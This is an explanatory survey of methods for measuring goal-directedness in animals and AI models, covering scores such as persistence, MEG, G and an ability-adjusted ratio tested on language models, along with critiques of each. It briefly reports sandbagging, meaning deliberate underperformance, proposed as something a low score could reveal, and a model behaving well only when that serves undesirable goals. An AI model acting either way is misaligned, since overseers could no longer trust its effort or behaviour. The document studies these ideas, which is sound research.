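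- Pick a sparse reward function, which gives almost no reward in most situations, then find a nearly optimal policy for it.

Sparse rewards represent simple goals, and earning them usually takes planning several steps ahead. A policy's score, G, is how many times more likely one of the reward-based methods is to produce it than a less purposeful method, such as picking a policy at random. A score of 1 means that the policy isn't evidence for either kind of method over the other.

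The mouse has four deterministic policies: go to the cheese, avoid it, always turn left and always turn right. A random pick produces each with probability ¼. If the rewards depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, going to it is optimal for half of all reward functions and avoiding it is optimal for the other half. Going to the cheese therefore has a G of ½ divided by ¼, or 2, and always turning left has a G of 0. But if every combination of cheese position and move has its own random reward, all four policies are equally likely to be optimal and each has a G of 1. G therefore depends, as MEG does, on what the goals may be about.

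Larger problems have too many reward functions to list, so Xu and Rivera use a classifier to estimate G. They produce equal numbers of policies by two methods, one of them reward-based, and train the classifier to tell which method produced each policy. If the classifier gives a policy an 80 per cent chance of coming from the reward-based method, G is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

One of the three test settings used random worlds with 10 states and 4 actions. Simple features were enough there to separate reward-based policies from random ones. The reward-based policies stayed in the same place less often and passed through states with more ways out. The same features could not separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary rewards.

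The results from a simulated taxi were inconclusive. In one check, Xu and Rivera sabotaged trained policies by changing 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the sabotaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals.

Finally, Xu and Rivera further trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from one random token (a word or piece of a word) in each text, others from ten, and others from every token. A classifier using the models' internal activations correctly ranked them by how sparse their training signal had been, even on a different set of problems. This doesn't show whether sparse training makes a model more goal-directed, and Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they had no independent standard to check against.

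Within a year, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticised this approach in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognise it. This does not directly refute Xu and Rivera's work, because their classifier read activations instead of weights and looked for the type of training instead of a particular goal.

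More recent work finds goal-related information in activations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids toward a goal square. They recovered a rough map from its activations, including the positions of the model and the goal. The prompt had told the model where to go, and finding an unstated goal is harder.

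Their behavioural tests are also relevant to how scores treat mistakes. In some grids, they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent's errors are spread evenly over the wrong moves. An observer who made that assumption, and counted the goal square as the only goal, would treat the pull towards the key as random error.

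### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard also attack MEG with three variations on the mouse.

In the first case, there is no cheese, so every policy is equally good at getting it and wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the definition is therefore too permissive, because any system would count as goal-directed toward anything beyond its influence. MacDermott and colleagues prove the opposite, that every policy scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. That is true but harmless, because MEG does not divide the score by its maximum, so every behaviour still scores zero.

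The case does expose a real gap in MEG, which can give a score of zero to an agent that is pursuing a goal. A mouse that searches every corner of the grid for cheese that is not there also scores zero for getting cheese, just as a knight who seeks the Holy Grail scores zero for finding it. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of evidence and warn that an agent may be goal-directed even when there is no evidence of it. An experimenter can look for better evidence by putting cheese in the grid on some runs, or by scoring the mouse on how much of the grid it searches.

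In the second variation, a stone takes the mouse's place. It cannot move, so the best behaviour for reaching the cheese looks the same as doing nothing. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the zero-influence result may already cover this case. The upper limit on MEG also covers it. A stone has only one option, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so its score must be zero.

In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility, which is all the proof of the zero-influence result requires, so the mouse scores zero for reaching the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the result applies, because the mouse makes choices that lead to different states along the way, but the proof doesn't require those states to be the same.

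The score can change if the observer describes the outcome in more detail. A mouse that always goes left scores zero for ending up in the black hole, but can score a full bit for entering it from the left. Rajcic and Søgaard cite this dependence as part of their case that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists. MacDermott and colleagues accept the dependence, and treat a MEG score as the evidence provided by one chosen set of variables.

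## Scoring what a system does against what it could do

Scores such as persistence and MEG depend only on what a system does, so a low value can reflect either weak abilities or weak pursuit of the goal. For example, a bored chess master and a beginner who concentrates hard may win the same share of their games. Lee and McShea's bacteria scored low on persistence partly because of how they swim.

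In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) try to separate ability from goal-directedness, which they treat as the extent to which a language model uses its abilities toward the goal in its instructions. They test the model on the separate parts of a task, estimate how well it would do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities, and compare that with how well it actually does.

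### The formula

The score combines three average returns, where a return is the number of points an outcome is worth:

Goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (attainable − random)

"Random" is the return from choosing at random, and "attainable" is the return the model would get by making full use of its abilities. If the random return is 2, the attainable return is 10 and the model gets 8, its score is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 0.75. A weaker model that also gets 8, but could not have got more, scores 1.

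A score below 0 means the model does worse than random choice, perhaps because it has misunderstood the task or is pursuing something else. A score above 1 means it does better on the whole task than predicted from its results on the parts. Unless this is luck, it suggests that the experimenter has underestimated the model's abilities. According to Everitt and colleagues, this could happen because the model finds the larger task more motivating or has more time during it to notice its mistakes.

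The formula has the same form as Lee and McShea's P, except that a score of 1 means the best the particular system can do rather than perfect movement. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that taking ability into account could help with their examples of a stone that craves cheese and a mouse that always ends up in a black hole. In both cases the attainable and random returns are equal, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the behaviour provides no evidence either way.

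### Stacking blocks

The experiments take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, which the model controls by typing commands. There are four main tasks:

- **Information Gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but every reading contains some error.
- **Cognitive Effort:** given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower tower is as high as possible.
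- **Plan and Execute:** solve the same problem, then build the towers.
- **Combined Task:** measure the blocks, choose the towers and build them.

The subtasks test whether the model can estimate a block's height, list the possible arrangements, work out how high the towers would be, pick the best arrangement, and build a specified arrangement.

One run of Cognitive Effort had blocks of 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 centimetres. They can be divided into two towers in three ways, and the lower tower is always the block that stands alone. Choosing at random gives an average lower tower of 7.88 centimetres. A model that can list and compare all three arrangements can always get 9.35, while one that can list only two, chosen at random, can average 8.87. If both models average 8.87, the stronger one scores 0.67 and the weaker one scores 1.

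Everitt and colleagues estimate the attainable return with 10,000 simulated attempts. For each simulation of the Combined Task, they draw measurement errors, building errors and the number of arrangements considered from the model's record on the subtasks, then calculate the height of the resulting lower tower.

Measuring the towers in inches doesn't change the score, but grading the outcomes differently can. Suppose the stronger model averages 8.87 by finding the best arrangement two thirds of the time and the second-best otherwise. If only the best arrangement earns a point, its score falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

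### Results from 2025

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask for each number of blocks. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but could not evaluate them systematically because these models often made up the environment's replies.

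Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined Task, but the gap was too small to be certain. In the forum post *GDM paper*, Thomas Kwa puts these two above 0.95 and GPT-4 above 0.7. He considers the test mostly saturated, leaving little room for better models to score higher.

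The models often measured too little. Every model took fewer readings of each block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. This mattered because the readings varied. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the same block four times and got results from 7.08 to 10.20 centimetres. It took ten readings in that run and built the tallest possible tower. In a run of the Combined Task, it measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and went ahead with a poor arrangement.

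The score depended on more than performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than other models on Plan and Execute, so their scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on that task, but about as many as expected from their subtask results, so they scored very high.

Models often do worse in long conversations, which could look like a lack of goal-directedness. To test for this effect, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they faced the whole task at once, so conversation length does not fully explain the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions.

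The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about each model. But all four tasks involve the same blocks and share several steps, so some agreement was likely anyway. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the score as a robust measure would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

They also counted how many readings a model took before giving its estimate. This ranked the models in a similar order, but weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, so a high count could reflect either persistence or a loop.

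Finally, they added a line to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions for the Information Gathering task. The model's performance improved when they urged it to "really go for it" and worsened when they told it that its answer did not matter. The effects were clearest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below what its abilities allowed.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published this score for newer models, but related tests have found similar shortfalls. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) first identifies questions that a model answers correctly three times out of three, then asks several of them together. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points when it answered ten such questions together from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model may have given each question less attention than it could have, which is the kind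 of shortfall Everitt and colleagues want to detect, or handling ten questions at once may be a harder skill, in which case the loss reflects ability.

*DoGBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write software documentation, found that agents often began drafting before they had enough evidence, a problem much like the missing measurements. Their effort was also almost unrelated to an item's difficulty, with a correlation of about 0.03. Total effort is an imperfect guide, however, because an agent can stop investigating early and then spend a long time polishing an incomplete account.

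Newer models also respond to encouragement. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Other models compared pairs of texts without knowing which instructions had produced them. An appeal to do well reliably improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, and texts written with the appeal won 77 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties.

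Promising a model an outcome it preferred made no detectable difference to its writing. Zhou and Ackerman had each model rank a set of outcomes, then told it that a sponsor would bring about one of them if its text won. Texts written for high-ranked outcomes won 51 per cent of comparisons against texts written for low-ranked ones, about what chance would produce. A model can therefore have consistent preferences between outcomes without working harder to bring about the ones it prefers.

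*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found that discouragement affected older models such as GPT-4o more reliably than encouragement did. Calling a task pointless lowered both effort and performance, while promises such as a $1,000 reward had mixed results.

These findings complicate the formula because the attainable return may depend on how the experimenter prompts the model. If encouragement improves a model's work on the subtasks, its results under ordinary instructions underestimate its abilities.

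### When the attainable return is wrong

An error in the attainable return can raise or lower the score. In both rows of this table, the random return is 2 and the model's return is 8.

| Problem | Estimated attainable return | True attainable return | Reported score | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subtasks leave out an ability that the model lacks | 10 | 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The model also underperforms on the subtasks | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.75 |

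A model may be able to do every step but lack the ability to see how the steps fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the run records and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, but on three of the tasks the researchers had to prompt the models to consider that their first arrangement might not be the best.

The problem may be worse in other subjects. *STaD* (2026) tested six models on three reasoning benchmarks and found that some lacked individual skills, while others had the skills but struggled to combine them. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), models that could solve the steps of a mathematics problem often failed the whole problem. This happened in 33 to 48 per cent of the groups of related problems, depending on the model, or 24 to 37 per cent excluding apparent grading errors. A score based only on the steps would count all of these failures as weak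 goal-directedness.

Arghal and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with simulated mazes. When they hid the parts of a maze that a model had not yet seen, both GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking revisited areas they had already explored and moved toward known dead ends. The researchers suspect that the models had not trained on similar problems. Because they could not tell limited ability from weak goal-directedness, they used fully visible mazes in their main study.

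The simulations draw the errors for each step independently, so they can misjudge what a model could achieve when its errors are correlated. Suppose a task has two steps and a model succeeds at each one 90 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, it should complete the task 81 per cent of the time. But if the same difficult cases cause both failures, it can succeed 90 per cent of the time. With a random return of 0, the model would then score 1.11 for doing its best, and it could score 1 while completing the task only 81 per cent of the time.

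**Underperformance on the subtasks.** Everitt and colleagues assume that a short subtask demands less goal-directedness than a long task. Their results support this, since the models fell short on the longer tasks, but cannot show a shortfall that affects subtasks and long tasks equally. For example, a model that always works at 80 per cent of its ability may score 1.

A model might hold back in this way if it objects to the purpose of the work. When Zhou and Ackerman told models that winning would fund a harmful cause, their texts won only about 40 per cent of comparisons with texts written without a sponsor, even excluding outright refusals. *GDM paper* proposes that an unexpectedly low goal-directedness score could be a warning sign of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. That would work only if the model held back more on the whole task than on its parts.

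A low score can also reflect a competing goal. Developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which discourages repeated measurement. The score measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the instructions, so a model that strongly pursues brevity can seem weakly goal-directed.

### Looking inside a model

A system can also fail because it has a false picture of its surroundings. A driver who follows an outdated map into a dead end may still be pursuing the destination single-mindedly. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues examined the behaviour and internal activations of GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through visible mazes toward a goal square.

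The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense walls. The model made the best available move 97 per cent of the time in the smallest mazes and 79 per cent in the largest. It always did so on open floors, but 67 per cent of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model's success did not depend on a familiar layout or direction.

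The model could also handle an intermediate goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal on every run. But when one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, it took that route on 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal on 71 per cent of runs with the useless key present, compared with 76 per cent when there was no key.

To find out what the model represented internally, Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. The probes were right about 70 per cent of the time. The predicted positions of the model and the goal were less than two squares off on average, but the probes located walls less accurately. After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75 to 60 per cent.

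Another probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves. It got the next move right 66 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned and 42 per cent before, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. It predicted longer plans better before reasoning than after, but even then it got all of the next five moves right only 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the information in the model's activations from the overall layout toward the immediate choice.

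Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the reconstructed maps. About 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct if the map had been accurate. They conclude that many failures come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The figure probably overstates how many mistakes false beliefs explain. Two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal, so an inaccurate map will make some mistakes look correct by chance. The reconstructed maps also matched the model's moves less well overall than the real mazes did (83 per cent compared with 87), perhaps because the maps reduced a blurred estimate of position to a single square. Testing how many mistakes a map with randomly shifted positions would explain would be a useful control.

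It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes found, since a probe can find information that plays little part in the model's decision. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect.

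Arghal and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone is not enough to establish how goal-directed a system is. Besides the problem of false beliefs, they point out that a system with undesirable goals might behave well when doing so serves those goals. Their study supports combining the two kinds of evidence but gives no method for turning them into a score.

A model instructed to avoid the goal square would presumably need to represent its position too, so locating the square in a model's internal states doesn't reveal the model's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a system's internal states may not fully specify what it is pursuing. A mouse could search for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. An observer who read its mind perfectly would find the colour, but would have to examine the mouse's surroundings to learn that its goal was cheese.

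## Why complex systems and rival metrics resist a single number

Each of these metrics scores a system against a specified goal. Specifying the goal is easy in a maze with one goal square. It is harder for people and other animals, which pursue many things at once, often in spaces that nobody has mapped and among others with goals of their own. The score then depends on choices that the measurer has to make and that the system's behaviour does not settle.

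### This cheese or any cheese

An observer who knows that a mouse is after cheese still doesn't know exactly what its goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether it wants this piece or any piece, whether it wants to eat now or secure the cheese for later, and whether it is really after relief from hunger. More generally, they argue that adding a condition to the description of a goal gives a narrower goal, and that the same behaviour may fit both. For example, a tennis player may be trying to win, or to win in under an hour.

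The choice can change the score a lot. Suppose a mouse chooses 100 times among three paths, one leading to cheddar, one to brie and one to nothing. It takes the cheddar path 50 times, the brie path 45 times and the empty path 5 times.

| Proposed goal | Good moves | Chance rate | P | MEG per decision (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheddar | 50% | 33% | 0.25 | 0.085 |
| Any cheese | 95% | 67% | 0.85 | 0.349 |

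The same 100 choices make the mouse look weakly directed toward cheddar and strongly directed toward cheese.

When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues keep the candidate with the highest score, which here is any cheese. But another candidate is that the mouse likes cheddar slightly more than brie, and both far more than nothing. That goal scores 0.350. Adding candidates can raise the highest score but never lower it, so the observer can't use this rule to decide when to stop adding detail.

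Experiments can narrow down the possible descriptions of a mouse's goal. If a mouse that has just eaten ignores the cheese, hunger probably matters, and if it runs just as eagerly to a piece of bread, the food probably doesn't have to be cheese. However, an experiment can only separate descriptions that somebody has thought of. There are more distinctions to draw with people. For example, Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether someone who wants to obtain cheese has succeeded once they receive the legal rights to it.

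### Many goals and changing goals

Goals also differ in how far ahead they lie. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that a cheetah's goal could equally be to catch prey or to produce offspring. Sleeping in the shade all afternoon doesn't help it catch prey but may help it produce offspring. They avoid the problem by considering only survival and reproduction, which makes sense for their purposes but leaves out most of what people do.

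A system that pursues two goals well can score badly on both. Suppose a person has to visit a bakery 100 metres to the east and a post office 100 metres to the west. They take the shortest possible trip, walking to the bakery and then to the post office, which covers 300 metres. If each metre counts as a move, only a third of the moves bring them closer to the bakery, so P for the bakery is −0.33. For the post office it is 0.33. An experimenter who knew about both errands could instead measure the walking distance left to complete them, and P would then be 1. But this requires knowing every goal the person has, and Levin and Resnik count as an agent's goals both concrete aims, such as drinking from a stream, and abstract ones, such as living a good life.

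The list may also change during the trip. If the person remembers halfway that they need milk and turns around, the observer has to decide whether this is a new goal or a lapse in pursuing the old ones. Orseau and colleagues handled this by allowing occasional switches of goal. But an observer who allows a new goal at every step can explain any walk perfectly, so the score depends on how readily the observer allows the goal to change.

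Anyone scoring a system must also decide whose goals to score. Levin and Resnik note that agents always consist of parts, and that the whole pursues goals on a different scale from those of its parts. A person trying to lose weight and the fat-storing cells in their body would get different scores for the same week.

### Spaces without a distance

The scores of Lee and McShea also require a distance to the goal, and thoughts and plans have no obvious one.

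Researchers can get a clear, repeatable number by choosing a distance to measure. *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* describes a search for the end states that networks of interacting genes can reach. The study represents a network's behaviour as a point in a space. It measures the network's sensitivity to a disturbance as the straight-line distance the disturbance shifts that point, divided by the extent of the undisturbed path.

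Straight-line distance in such a space depends on how the axes are scaled relative to each other. Suppose a cell is regulating two proteins, A and B. It starts 3 units from its target for A and 4 units from its target for B, so its distance from the combined target is 5. It then moves to 4 units from the target for A and 2 from the target for B. The distance falls to about 4.5, so the move counts as progress. If the experimenter measures B in units ten times as large, the distance rises from about 3.0 to 4.0, and the same move counts as a setback. Dividing by the length of the path doesn't help, because it rescales both axes together. P uses only the order of distances, but even that order can change with the units.

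This problem doesn't arise in ordinary space, because a metre north and a metre east are the same length. There is no comparable standard for how much of protein A equals a given amount of protein B, or how much progress on a plan's budget equals a day saved on its schedule.

An obvious measure of distance from a goal can also penalise the most purposeful moves. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* compares a system to something moving across a landscape in which lower is better. A simple system always goes downhill, but one that knows more of the landscape may climb in a particular direction to reach a lower valley, which the paper treats as the mark of goal-directed behaviour. Scoring each step by its height would count that climb as a series of bad moves.

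Some problems allow a better measure of distance from the goal. Someone solving a Rubik's cube often has to break up a finished side, which looks like a step backwards. But a computer can work out the fewest turns needed to solve the cube from any position, and by that count, breaking up the side may bring the cube closer to solved. This measure requires a complete list of possible moves and a definite end state, and a person writing a novel or planning a career has neither.

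### Two mice

MEG needs a model of what influences what, though it doesn't need a distance. The usual models describe one agent acting in an environment that has no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard show what this leaves out with an example of two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. Neither mouse knows where it is. Each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they move simultaneously.

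If each mouse's decision depends on the other's, the influences form a loop. The standard calculation works through influences in order, so it has no starting point. Game theory can handle the loop by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither mouse could do better by changing only its own. The observer must first decide whether the mice are cooperating or competing. In a cooperative version, both benefit whichever of them finds the cheese. In a competitive version, a mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese must work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A successful bluff would count as a run of bad moves under P.

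The calculation grows quickly. Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right at each step. If it learns nothing along the way, its plan is a list of turns, but if it sees another mouse's earlier moves at each step, its plan has to cover every sequence of moves the other might make.

| Steps | Plans without the other mouse | Plans that respond to the other mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
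| 3 | 8 | 128 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 32 | about 2.1 billion |

An algorithm can solve the game in stages instead of listing every plan, but Rajcic and Søgaard report that the work still grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Another approach models what one mouse believes about the other, including what the other believes about the first, and so on without end. Research that Rajcic and Søgaard cite suggests that people stop after two or three levels. An observer could stop there too, but the score would then depend on the cut-off.

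They conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness computationally intractable, which is too strong for some purposes. To score one of two mice, an experimenter can replace the other with a robot that follows a fixed rule, even one that responds to the first mouse. The robot is then part of the environment, and the ordinary calculation works. The score describes the mouse when paired with that robot, and a different robot might give a different score. Scoring two animals that are both learning about each other remains hard, and that is the normal situation for people.

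### The wasp and the trap

Morgan Rogers's *Goal-directedness* proposes a definition that doesn't depend on distance. Under this definition, a system is goal-directed to the extent that its goals explain its behaviour more simply than a mechanical description does. This resembles Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, but Rogers hoped to make goal-directedness a matter of degree, with a score that changes only slightly when the environment or the available information does.

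Rogers also wanted to keep goal-directedness separate from competence, so that a zebra swimming across a river as fast as it can would get the same score whether or not a crocodile catches it.

A wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water and dies there shows why goal-directedness is hard to measure. If an observer judges explanations by how well they predict what happened, "the wasp wants to be in the trap" does better than "the wasp wants sugar", because a wasp that was good at collecting sugar would have taken it back to the nest.

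Rogers proposes including the wasp's limitations in the explanation. "The wasp wants sugar and doesn't realise that it can't get out" predicts the same behaviour without giving the wasp a wish to die. More observations would also help. If the experimenter puts sugar in an open dish beside an empty trap, the wasp should go to the dish, which a wish to die would not predict.

But once an explanation can include false beliefs and poor planning, almost any goal can be made to fit the behaviour, as the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued. A chess player who keeps winning may want to win and be good at planning. The player could also want to lose and plan so badly that they always choose the move that serves this goal worst. Both explanations predict exactly the same moves, and the second takes only slightly longer to state, so a preference for simple explanations gives an observer little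 reason to choose between opposite goals. The observer can rule out the second explanation as absurd, but only by relying on prior knowledge of what players are like.

The simplest explanation also depends on the language in which the observer writes it. Suppose the observer is explaining a thermostat in a language that has a single instruction for "keep the room at 20 degrees". The mechanical rule, "heat below 20 and stop at 20", takes two instructions, so the goal is the simpler explanation. In a language with no instruction for "keep", the observer has to spell out that the thermostat compares the results of its possible actions and picks the one nearest to 20. If that takes four instructions, the mechanical rule is simpler.

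Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest description by no more than a constant, because a program of fixed length can translate between any two general-purpose languages. If describing a chess program by its goal saves a million instructions, a translator of a few thousand won't change which description is shorter, but for a thermostat it can. Unlike the other difficulties, this one is therefore worst for simple systems. Rogers expected something similar and noted that saying a ball "wants" to accelerate toward the ground is about as simple as describing its fall.

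A system's score also depends on what the observer knows. Rogers points out that falling objects became much easier to explain without goals once people understood gravity. New information can also make behavior easier to explain with a goal. Suppose an animal collects some pebbles and leaves others that look identical. It seems to choose at random until someone discovers that the collected ones all carry a faint scent, and then a goal explains its choices simply. The animal's score would rise even though the animal hadn't changed.

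### What a score of 1 means

Researchers have responded to these difficulties by inventing more scores. Each score handles some of the difficulties in its own way, and even a value of 1 means something different from one score to another.

| Score | What a value of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Persistence (P) | Every move is a good one |
| Plasticity (Q) | Typical paths are as short as possible |
| MEG per decision, in bits | The goal makes the observed choices twice as probable, on average, as random choice does |
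| Everitt and colleagues' ratio | A model does as well as its abilities allow |
| Xu and Rivera's G | The policy is no evidence for either way of producing it |
| Search efficiency, from Chis-Ciure and Levin | The organism uses a tenth of the resources of a random walk |

The number of components is growing too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, divides goal-directed behaviour into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation. It also describes a test that Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent, which divides intentionality into purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. An evaluator who followed both schemes would have nine results before reaching any of the scores in the table.

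### Merging scores

Lee and McShea's results show the problem with averaging the components, which is the obvious way to get a single number. The table below uses the bacteria's Q for the first goal line and the person's P within 4 units of the heat source. The ordinary average is half the sum of P and Q, and the geometric mean is the square root of their product.

| | P | Q | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
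|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | 0.04 | 0.714 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Person | 0.43 | 0.176 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The bacteria rank first on the ordinary average but the person ranks first on the geometric mean, so the ranking depends on how the scores are merged. These results can't be used to compare the two species, because their experiments were too different.

Even with the ordinary average, the order depends on the weights, and the bacteria rank first only if Q gets more than about 42 per cent of the total weight. The order also depends on details of the experiment. With the second goal line, where Q was 0.502, the bacteria's equally weighted average falls to 0.27 and the person ranks first.

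The two averages reflect different views of what goal-directedness is. The ordinary average lets high plasticity make up for low persistence. The geometric mean mostly does not, and is zero for a system with no persistence, however direct its paths are. It also can't be used with negative values, so it would fail for the band of the bacterial channel where P was −0.008. Nobody knows how far one property can compensate for the other, and a researcher would need to know that to choose a formula.

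A researcher could base the weights on expert judgement, for example by asking biologists to rank familiar systems and choosing the weights that best reproduce their ranking. The merged score would apply the experts' opinions to new cases, which could be useful, but it could not settle disputes among the experts. Someone who thinks the ball in the bowl has no goal would want different weights from someone who thinks it has a minimal one.

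They could also come from data. Intelligence researchers give many tests to many people and find that people who do well on one tend to do well on others, which gives the researchers a reason to extract a common factor. Doing the same for goal-directedness would require scoring many systems on many measures under comparable conditions, and no one seems to have done this. Even then, there might be no common factor, because Lee and McShea think that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, and the more independent they are, the less their scores would correlate.

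If one system scores higher than another on every component, it also scores higher on any weighted average with positive weights. For other pairs, the ranking can depend on the weights chosen, and one remedy is to leave those pairs unranked.

### The argument that no objective measure is possible

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, however good the formula. Their argument has roughly five steps:

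1. To score behaviour, an observer must first describe the agent, its goal and its surroundings in a formal model.
2. The behaviour does not determine this description. The observer chooses how finely to specify the goal and whether to treat other agents as part of the environment, and these choices affect the score.
3. Looking inside the system does not settle the matter, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal and because part of what makes something a goal may lie outside the system.
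4. Behavioural scores take their justification from Dennett, for whom ascribing a goal is warranted when it helps with prediction. Several ascriptions can pass this test in different contexts, so there need not be one correct goal.
5. A score therefore reveals how well a model fits a system. It does not reveal a property that the system has independently of the model.

The first two steps are well supported, as the examples of the cheddar and the two mice illustrate. The third rests partly on an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, in which classifiers could not predict from a network's weights which of two tasks it had learned.

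Both tasks were to sort points into two groups that a straight boundary could separate, but the points in each task came from a different pair of bell-shaped distributions. Rajcic and Søgaard tried linear and non-linear classifiers. They acknowledge that the classifiers may still be at fault, but they think the deeper reason is that a network's weights do not encode its goal directly.

Raw weights are an unpromising place to look. Swapping two units in a network's hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any output. Ten hidden units can be arranged in more than 3.6 million such equivalent ways, and a classifier that takes the weights as a plain list may detect no similarity between them. An observer could avoid this problem by giving every network the same test points and comparing the answers, which will differ if the two tasks require different boundaries.

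The experiment therefore supports the claim that one goal can have many internal forms, but not the claim that a network's goal can't be found. It is also a stretch to call sorting points a goal. Arghal and colleagues read a language model's activations instead of its weights and recovered the approximate position of the square the model was heading toward.

Rajcic and Søgaard also support the third step with a study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found brain activity that tracked how far the animals had progressed through a task. They take this to mean that the mice did not need to represent the goal itself in order to reach it. A probe for a representation of the cheese could fail in such an animal even though the animal reliably finds cheese. A signal that tracks progress toward a goal is still evidence of the goal, so the search is harder but may still succeed.

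The last two steps of the argument are convincing if "objective" means that one number is correct however anyone describes the system, but not if it means that competent observers will agree. A mouse that goes to the cheese on 80 per cent of its moves scores 0.278 bits for anyone who uses the same model and the same goal. Observers can disagree about which goal to score and still agree on every result.

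Rajcic and Søgaard accept much of this. They are open to treating the scores as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions prominently. Their own proposal is to simulate many agents interacting and observe how goal-directed behaviour arises, without first assigning goals to any of them. They acknowledge that people's use of AI agents keeps changing, so a simulation that is realistic now may not stay realistic. Anyone comparing how persistent two simulated agents are would also still have to choose what to count.

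### Agency and frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency, which they define as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They start from four conditions that a system must meet to have it, and argue that each depends on a choice by the observer:

- **A boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of them or part of their surroundings.
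- **Being the source of its own actions.** A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wrecking ball knocks a wall over. But in a formal causal model, whether something counts as an agent can depend on which variables the modeller included.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
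- **Adaptation.** A system that responds differently to different inputs seems adaptive. But an observer could also describe it as following one fixed rule that never changes.

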